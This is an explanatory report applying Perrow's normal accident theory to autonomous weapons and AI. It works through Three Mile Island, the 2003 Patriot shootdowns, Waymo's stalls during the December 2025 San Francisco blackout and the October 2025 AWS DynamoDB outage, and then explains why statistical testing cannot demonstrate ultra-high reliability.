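# Complexity and coupling in AI and autonomous systems: can unanticipated interactions be guarded against?

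## What complexity and coupling are, and why they make some accidents hard to foresee

Normal accident theory is an attempt, from the sociology of organisations, to explain why some technologies have serious accidents that their designers did not foresee. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. He traced the danger mainly to the connections between the plant's parts, and less to faulty parts or careless staff. Since about 2014, researchers working on arms control and artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the theory to autonomous weapons and other systems that run on software. The practical questions are whether engineers can plan, test and understand such systems completely before use, and what protection remains if they cannot.

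### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or not visible at the time. In such a system, according to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note by the US agency for healthcare research, no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. A large system can still be what Perrow calls linear. An assembly line may have many stations, but a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later stage has connections that cut across the sequence, and problems can spread through them. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry, lists the traits that make a system complex, including parts that stand close together, feedback loops, controls that act on one another,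 instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly, and common-mode connections. In a common-mode connection, several parts depend on the same thing, so one cause can disable them all at once (a common-mode failure).

Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that a change in one quickly and directly changes another. Slack is spare time, capacity or separation that lets the system absorb a disturbance before it spreads. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, they must happen in a fixed order, and only one method achieves the goal. The only buffers and substitutes are those designers built in beforehand, whereas in a loosely coupled process people can find substitutes on the spot.

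Perrow crossed the two properties to make a chart with four corners. One familiar example of each is enough to show the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A dam is easy to understand, but when one part fails, nobody can isolate the failure, and other parts fail too. A university has many unexpected interactions, but one dean can stand in for another, and staff can delay or retract a mistaken decision. A post office has little trouble with either unexpected interactions or spreading failures. The chemical plant has both problems, as do nuclear plants.

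The chart has no units. Perrow placed each system by its traits, and the placements can change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes put distance between aircraft, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. Perrow observes that almost all systems that began in the dangerous corner, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled, have become more linear or more loosely coupled.

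### Component failures and system accidents

In a component failure accident, parts break or people err, and the designers could have traced the path from the fault to the damage. In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several failures, which may be small, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, makes clear that the distinction depends on whether the interaction was anticipated, not on the number of deaths. Perrow therefore did not class some of the best-known disasters of the 1980s as system accidents. In Perrow's judgement, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all came from large, avoidable mistakes.

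In a system accident, complexity produces an unexpected interaction that is hidden from the operators, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work out what is happening.

"Normal" here means built into the system, and such accidents can be very rare. Even a rare event becomes almost certain if the system is used enough times. If an unforeseen combination has probability *p* of occurring in each use, independently of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and a million uses, the chance is about 63 per cent. Designers cannot calculate *p* for a combination they have not thought of.

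### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

The plant had two water circuits. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where the heat turned water in the second circuit, called feedwater, into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, containing water and steam, kept the primary loop at the right pressure, and a relief valve on top of it could release excess pressure. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps began to stop.

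| Time | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A faulty valve lets water leak into the air lines that work the feedwater purifiers | Failure |
| 0 s | The purifier valves close and the pumps stop, probably because of the leak | Interaction: water in an air line cuts off reactor cooling |
| 2–8 s | The turbine shuts down, the relief valve opens, and control rods drop and stop the chain reaction | Normal response |
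| 13 s | The relief valve sticks open and coolant escapes | Failure |
| 13 s | A panel light shows that the power which opened the valve is off, and the operators assume the valve has shut | Design failure: the light tracks the power, not the valve |
| 14 s | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both lines; a maintenance tag covers one of the two warning lights | Failure (the valves) and interaction (the tag) |
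| 1 min 45 s | The steam generators boil dry; the reactor water heats, expands and pushes up the level in the pressuriser | Interaction: a feedwater fault distorts a reading in the primary loop |
| 2 min | Two emergency pumps start to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor | Normal response |
| About 4 min 30 s | The operators stop one of these pumps and throttle the other | Interaction: a rule against one danger defeats the protection against another |
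| 5 min 30 s | Water in the reactor turns to steam and pushes more water into the pressuriser | Interaction: the loop empties while its gauge rises |

The operators cut the injection because they saw a high and rising water level in the pressuriser. In ordinary running, a high level meant that the loop had plenty of water, and their training had taught them never to let the loop fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure. A superintendent who arrived at about 4:45 had never before seen a high level together with low pressure. About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and one operator later recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away.

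The leak continued until 6:22, when someone closed a backup valve. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core. By Perrow's account, more than half of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks the accident as the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though its small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

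Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the staff would have handled any one of them easily. NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), a bulletin issued eight days after the accident, lists six potential human, design and mechanical failures. The exact number is not very important and depends on how finely one divides the events.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, quotes with approval Perrow's remark that the operators could not have been aware of any of the early failures. That is nearly right for the first seconds, although the second warning light was not covered by a tag and nobody knows why the operators missed it. The remark is less convincing for the next two hours. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200 degrees as the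 sign of an open valve. The crew discounted this reading, the best clue to the open valve, because they knew a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time.

### Planned, understood, anticipated, guarded against

Twenty years after Perrow's book, Nancy Leveson described the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson wrote that engineers are designing systems whose potential interactions "cannot be thoroughly planned, understood, anticipated, or guarded against".

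To plan interactions, designers must decide in advance which parts may affect which others, and keep the rest apart. Nobody at Three Mile Island planned for water in an air line to stop the feedwater. To understand an interaction, someone must be able to explain what the whole system will do from how its parts behave. Leveson writes that only a few experts can do this for some systems, and that even they sometimes have incomplete information. Anticipating an interaction takes imagination as well as knowledge, because a person may understand every part and still not think of a particular combination and order of events. The reactor's designers knew that water boils, but according to Perrow they had not conceived that pockets of steam could give the operators misleading information.

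A guard can work without this kind of foresight. A containment building holds back radioactive material however it escaped the core, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in most of what the damaged core released. The word "thoroughly" also limits Leveson's claim. Engineers already plan, understand, anticipate and guard against many interactions, and the problem is the ones they miss.

### Perrow's conclusion and its critics

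Perrow wrote in his book that if systems are complex, tightly coupled and able to kill hundreds of people at once, society must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". Redesign would mean making interactions more linear and coupling looser. Perrow accepted that trying harder would reduce failures a good deal, but thought it would not be enough for some systems. Adding backups may not help, because they are additional parts that can interact.

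Part of the difficulty is organisational. Tight coupling favours central control, because a fast, fixed process needs immediate orders from people who can see all of it. Complexity favours local control, because only the operators near the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to combine the two.

High-reliability researchers, who study organisations such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres, dispute the claim that accidents are inevitable. They hold that good design and management can keep hazardous work extremely safe. Systems-safety engineers dispute the claim on other grounds. Leveson accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but thinks engineers can reduce or eliminate dysfunctional interactions. She compares software with the high-pressure steam engines of the nineteenth century, whose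 boilers kept exploding until engineers understood how steam behaved inside them. In the arithmetic above, Perrow and these critics disagree about whether *p* can keep falling.

### Where autonomous weapons and AI fall on the chart

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines an autonomous system as one that operates without human intervention, in the physical world or in software, and selects its actions from some assessment of its surroundings. This definition excludes automated machines, which follow fixed rules. Scharre's definition is wider and includes toasters and thermostats. A learned component is a part, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. Autonomous systems can work without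 learned components, and a program that has learned to label photographs may not be autonomous.

John Borrie of UNIDIR gave a talk in October 2014 on catastrophic accidents in complex weapon systems. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the talk and developed the argument at length. Scharre argues that many modern military systems are as complex as a nuclear plant, and that some are also tightly coupled. Requiring a human operator to approve each shot provides slack that a fully autonomous weapon lacks.

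Scharre's main evidence is two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, the software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft did not work, and the operator approved the shot. This is a doubtful case of a system accident, because the identification system had performed just as poorly in many training exercises. The second, nine days later, fits Perrow's definition better. Interference probably created a false missile track. The crew brought the battery to "ready" without realising that doing so in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire, and its missile hit a US Navy jet. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on the jet.

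UNIDIR grouped autonomous weapons with nuclear plants, calling them "likely" to be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. This was a forecast, since few if any such weapons were in service. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument from weapons to AI in general. Many AI applications are opaque and act faster than a reactor does, and Maas thought it plausible that they are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Maas made an exception for uses such as criminal sentencing, where a program's output takes effect only through slow human institutions. The argument is based on the traits of the technology and a handful of incidents, without a comparison of accident rates.

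Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed "current AI" with universities on the chart, as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They placed "future AI models" beside nuclear plants. They also proposed two further sources of risk: AI models are easy to obtain, and they work only up to a certain level of accuracy.

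Some of these writers use Perrow's term more loosely than he did. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as the theory had outlined, and UNIDIR lists it as an example of failure despite careful design, but Perrow counted it among the avoidable accidents. Such examples show that complicated technology is dangerous, but not that its accidents are inevitable.

They also disagree about coupling. UNIDIR called machine-learning systems tightly coupled because a single opaque network often does the whole job, while Bianchi and colleagues looked at the links between one model and the next. Both descriptions can be true of the same product. The links to the outside world probably matter more for accidents, and those are a matter of choice. A language model has slack around it if a clerk reads its answers before acting on them, but almost none if it is wired to a car's brakes and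 steering.

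## How parts that work as designed can fail together

Engineers usually specify and test each part by itself. A part can meet its specification every time and still contribute to an accident, because the specification leaves out what the other parts will be doing at the same time. Diagrams often omit the links that matter, such as a queue shared by hundreds of machines or a crew's habit of trusting a screen.

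### Five routes to harm

Interactions cause harm in at least five ways, and one accident often involves several. The simplest is overloading a shared resource. Suppose a help desk can answer 100 requests a minute. It keeps up with 95 a minute, but at 110 the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes three minutes to reach the front. If people who get no answer ask again, the queue grows even faster.

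Parts can also fail together in a common-mode failure, where a single cause disables several of them. An earthquake in 2011 cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its backup diesel generators started as intended. Scharre recounts that the tsunami from the same earthquake then topped the plant's 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Identical software can also cause machines to fail together. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line.

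Two automatic processes can undo each other's work even when each follows its own rule correctly, because one changes something that the other has already checked or is still using. Trading algorithms and teams of AI agents can also interfere with each other in this way.

A safety feature can also cause trouble outside the setting its designers had in mind. Stopping is sensible when one self-driving car can't interpret its surroundings, but if dozens stop on the same street, they can block ambulances.

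Finally, an operator may misunderstand what the system is doing and act on that mistake, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut the cooling water. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its airspeed indicators froze and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally when they took over. By Scharre's account, the pilots repeatedly misread its behaviour and put it into a stall, partly because the displays and automatic functions were hard to interpret.

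### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo runs a taxi service with driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member who confirms that it is safe to go but does not drive the car. The car waits until the answer comes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published in the following days.

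Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, give the times of the main events. Waymo (2026) wrote one. San Francisco's transport agency wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
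| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a robotaxi in the way and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, answers slow down, and some cars stay at junctions |
| 5:28 | Staff call Waymo's hotline about a robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
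| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a robotaxi that is blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) incorrectly gives the number of stops as the number of cars.

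The waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and some robotaxis blocked others. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require staff to release the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the assistance system treats each car as independent.

Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services also queued. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes.

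There may also have been a common-mode failure. The power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, and LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* includes a statement from a Waymo spokesperson that the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests. If both explanations are right, the power cut increased the demand for help and also made help harder to deliver.

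A test of one car at one dark junction, with an attentive assistant, would have shown nothing wrong. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts, which were in effect the same test. Some invented figures show why success on that scale was misleading. If each of 800 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about eight cars will need it at any moment, and hardly ever more than 17. If a power cut raises the share to 10 per cent, each car still manages by itself 90 per cent of the time, but about 80 cars will need help at once.

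Working this out took no unusual knowledge. Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case", because California often loses power. An earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, had also given warning of trouble with the hotline. Dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Waymo described the December outage as a novel challenge, which is a fair description of its size but not of its mechanism. Perrow's test is whether anyone anticipated the interaction, so this is a doubtful example of a system accident.

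Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", saying that the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. The timeline supports this view, since Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after the surge in requests began. But management and software are hard to separate here, because Waymo's engineers chose to make the cars wait for an answer, even when stopped in a traffic lane.

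Waymo made corrections for both its staff and its cars. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark a district as blacked out. A Waymo product director said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a district do not need to contact remote assistance about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to KQED's report on the same hearing, Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo's representatives could not say how many staff the company had added to handle surges.

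These corrections deal with dark traffic lights, but other events have since stopped the cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). According to the station's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor then wrote to California's transportation secretary that state rules did not adequately cover major incidents. The letter also mentioned reports that the manual overrides for public-safety staff had not worked as designed. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

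### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, its database service, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that keeps DynamoDB's internet addresses up to date.

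Programs find an internet service through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB uses so many machines, and they change so often, that AWS automated the updates to DynamoDB's directory entries. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, a list of the machines that should receive traffic. Programs called Enactors copy the plans into the directory. AWS runs three Enactors in separate locations so the others can continue if one fails. On 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly, and its work conflicted with another's.

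| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks, correctly, that its plan is newer than the one in use | |
| 2 | Meets long delays and keeps retrying | Picks up a much newer plan and quickly applies it everywhere |
| 3 | Writes its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address, without repeating the check | Starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now the one in use |

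The directory entry for DynamoDB's main address was now empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. It was reasonable to check that a plan is new, to keep trying, and to remove old plans, taking each rule by itself. AWS added the extra Enactors for resilience, but the collision could not have happened with only one. This fits Perrow's warning that backups are additional parts that can interact.

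Engineers restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40, less than three hours after the failure began. The wider disruption continued until 2:20 in the afternoon. Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, using a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When it came back, the software tried to re-establish so many leases across the region that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and further attempts joined the queue. The software stopped making progress, a state that AWS calls congestive collapse. The company had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began to restart the software machine by machine,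 which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

A safety feature then prolonged the trouble. New servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment. The checking system withdrew this equipment, put it back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes withdrew it again. The extra work overloaded the checking system and set off automatic failovers, which removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failovers, which brought the healthy equipment back.

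AWS's customer support site had a similar weakness. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-data system if that system's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the account-data system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Testing one Enactor would not have revealed the fault, and testing two would have revealed it only if one stalled for long enough between its check and its last write. AWS calls the interaction unlikely, but programmers have long known that a check can go out of date before the action that depends on it. A reviewer who asked what would happen if an Enactor stalled at that point could have found the problem. The collapse of the leases was probably easier to foresee, since it required only that many machines recover together, without any special timing. AWS has since said that it is building tests of this recovery to supplement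 its existing large-scale tests, and that it has switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it corrects the timing fault.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, the Patriot crew's understanding of the machine was one of the interacting parts. In late March 2003, a battery was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve each shot. A British Tornado had three protections: the software that classified targets, the electronic equipment that identified friendly aircraft, and the operator's judgement. The software misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and neither the identification equipment nor the operator caught the mistake, so the battery shot down the Tornado and killed its crew.

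Scharre calls the three protections separate and independent, but evidence in the same paper suggests they may not be. A US Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If operators accept whatever label the software gives, their approval is not a separate check. Suppose each protection fails once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million. If the operator always agrees with the software, they will all fail once in 10,000, and if the identification equipment is also not working, once in a hundred.

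Training exercises had revealed the fault in the identification equipment, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The operators' weakness was harder to see, because in an exercise where the software's labels are correct, an operator who always agrees with them gets the same results as one who weighs the evidence.

After the loss of the Tornado, American forces kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery showed a false missile track, possibly because radars in a non-standard arrangement had interfered with one another. The battery was still in automatic-fire mode, so it launched a missile as soon as the operator switched it from standby to "ready". The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. It may have locked on to the jet simply because the jet was nearby when the missile's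 seeker switched on.

Standby was a safety measure, and it worked until an operator who had forgotten the firing mode, or did not know about it, had a reason to switch out of standby. Anyone who knew the controls could have predicted what "ready" would do in that mode. The false track was harder to predict, because testing a single radar in its standard position might not produce the interference. Investigators never established why the missile hit the jet, so nobody knows which test would have revealed that part of the accident.

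The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Because the sample is so small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The Defense Science Board instead compared the shootdowns with the number of times a Patriot battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, it put that number in the millions. If there were two million such observations, the rate would be one shootdown per million, and an exercise with a thousand observations would have had about one chance in a thousand of producing any.

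## Why no test programme can cover every case

A larger Patriot exercise would have had a better chance of producing a shootdown, but no test programme can be large enough to cover every case. That would mean trying every input, state and sequence of events that a system could meet, and all but the simplest systems have too many to try. Testers can instead run a sample of cases and reason statistically from the results, but if a failure is very rare, the sample has to be impractically large.

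### Counting the combinations

In a system with 100 parts, any two might affect each other, which makes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs to examine. There are 161,700 groups of three. If a group of any size might matter, the number of groups is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, because each part can be either in the group or out of it. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

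Much smaller systems have the same problem. A device with 34 on/off settings has 2³⁴ combinations, about 17 billion. Testing them all at one a second would take 544 years, and each additional setting doubles the time. A fast simulator could run all 17 billion, but those combinations don't include the order or timing of events. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 different orders. The collision between AWS's Enactors also depended on timing, which no list of settings would include.

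A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so one test covers many cases. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software lacks this continuity. Software fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", and a program that handles the values 30 and 40 correctly may still fail at 35.

These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect, because most of the 2¹⁰⁰ groups contain parts that never affect each other. Testers can also cover every pair or triple of settings with far fewer tests than they would need to cover every combination. But any count depends on a list of parts, which may be incomplete. To cover the accident at Three Mile Island, a test plan for the reactor's cooling would have had to include the air lines of the feedwater purifiers.

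### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could be after such a run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*, so

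*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* trials in a row, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. After 3,000 passes, for example, the limit is one failure in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the passes alone cannot show that. The rule also works with hours or miles in place of trials.

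Critical equipment in airliners is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable.

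In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

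They then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from debugging. As programmers find and fix faults, a program fails less often, and a reliability growth model projects this trend forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second, because it would cause failures so rarely.

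Real debugging records show the same diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of tests on a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

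Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, joint failures will occur about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they actually occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers would think the system is more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

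Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions each ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team gets an input wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too. Using several versions does improve reliability, but engineers cannot calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

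The numbers are more manageable for some systems, such as an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong, so testers can simulate years of demands quickly. Littlewood and Strigini look back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and reject the idea that they had set a fixed ceiling on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget. They also note that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

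Reliability requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and a newer reactor design called for no more than one failure in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, that raises the number of test demands from 30 million to 3 billion. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

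### What prior evidence can add

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test results, but engineers usually know other relevant things, such as how simple the design is and how the team's earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The engineer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises it in the light of the tests. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has already run for *t₀* hours without failing will run for another *t* hours with probability

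(*b* + *t₀*) / (*b* + *t₀* + *t*)

Here *b* represents the prior, which acts like failure-free hours already completed before testing begins. Someone with no prior knowledge sets *b* at zero. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to justify even odds on the next billion.

Suppose engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. They would need prior evidence equivalent to the other 999,000 hours, so almost all their confidence would come from what they believed before the test.

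The argument therefore depends on whether such a strong prior can be justified. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target. "Success" also means that each earlier product reached ultra-high reliability, which its makers could not have confirmed before release. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long, clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

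A small doubt about a reliability estimate can also matter more than the estimate itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that some uncertainty about dependability claims is inevitable and that expert judgement will continue to play a part. An expert might be 99.9 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a billion demands, but unable to rule out any higher failure rate. In the worst case, the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in a thousand, almost entirely because of that 0.1 per cent doubt.

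Some complex products have nevertheless proved extremely reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for their reliability came after deployment, from many switches running for many years, and robotaxis now provide the same kind of evidence.

### What robotaxi mileage can now show

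*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

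The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no failures. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Less serious outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. For reported injuries, the failure-free minimum was 3.9 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions, including RAND's, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters much more when the improvement is large. For cars that are 80 per cent safer, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a perfect record needs 275 million. An exact calculation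 gives about 580 million, which is still a lot of driving but feasible for a large fleet.

Waymo's fleet is approaching these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

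Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences the company gives.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
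| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |

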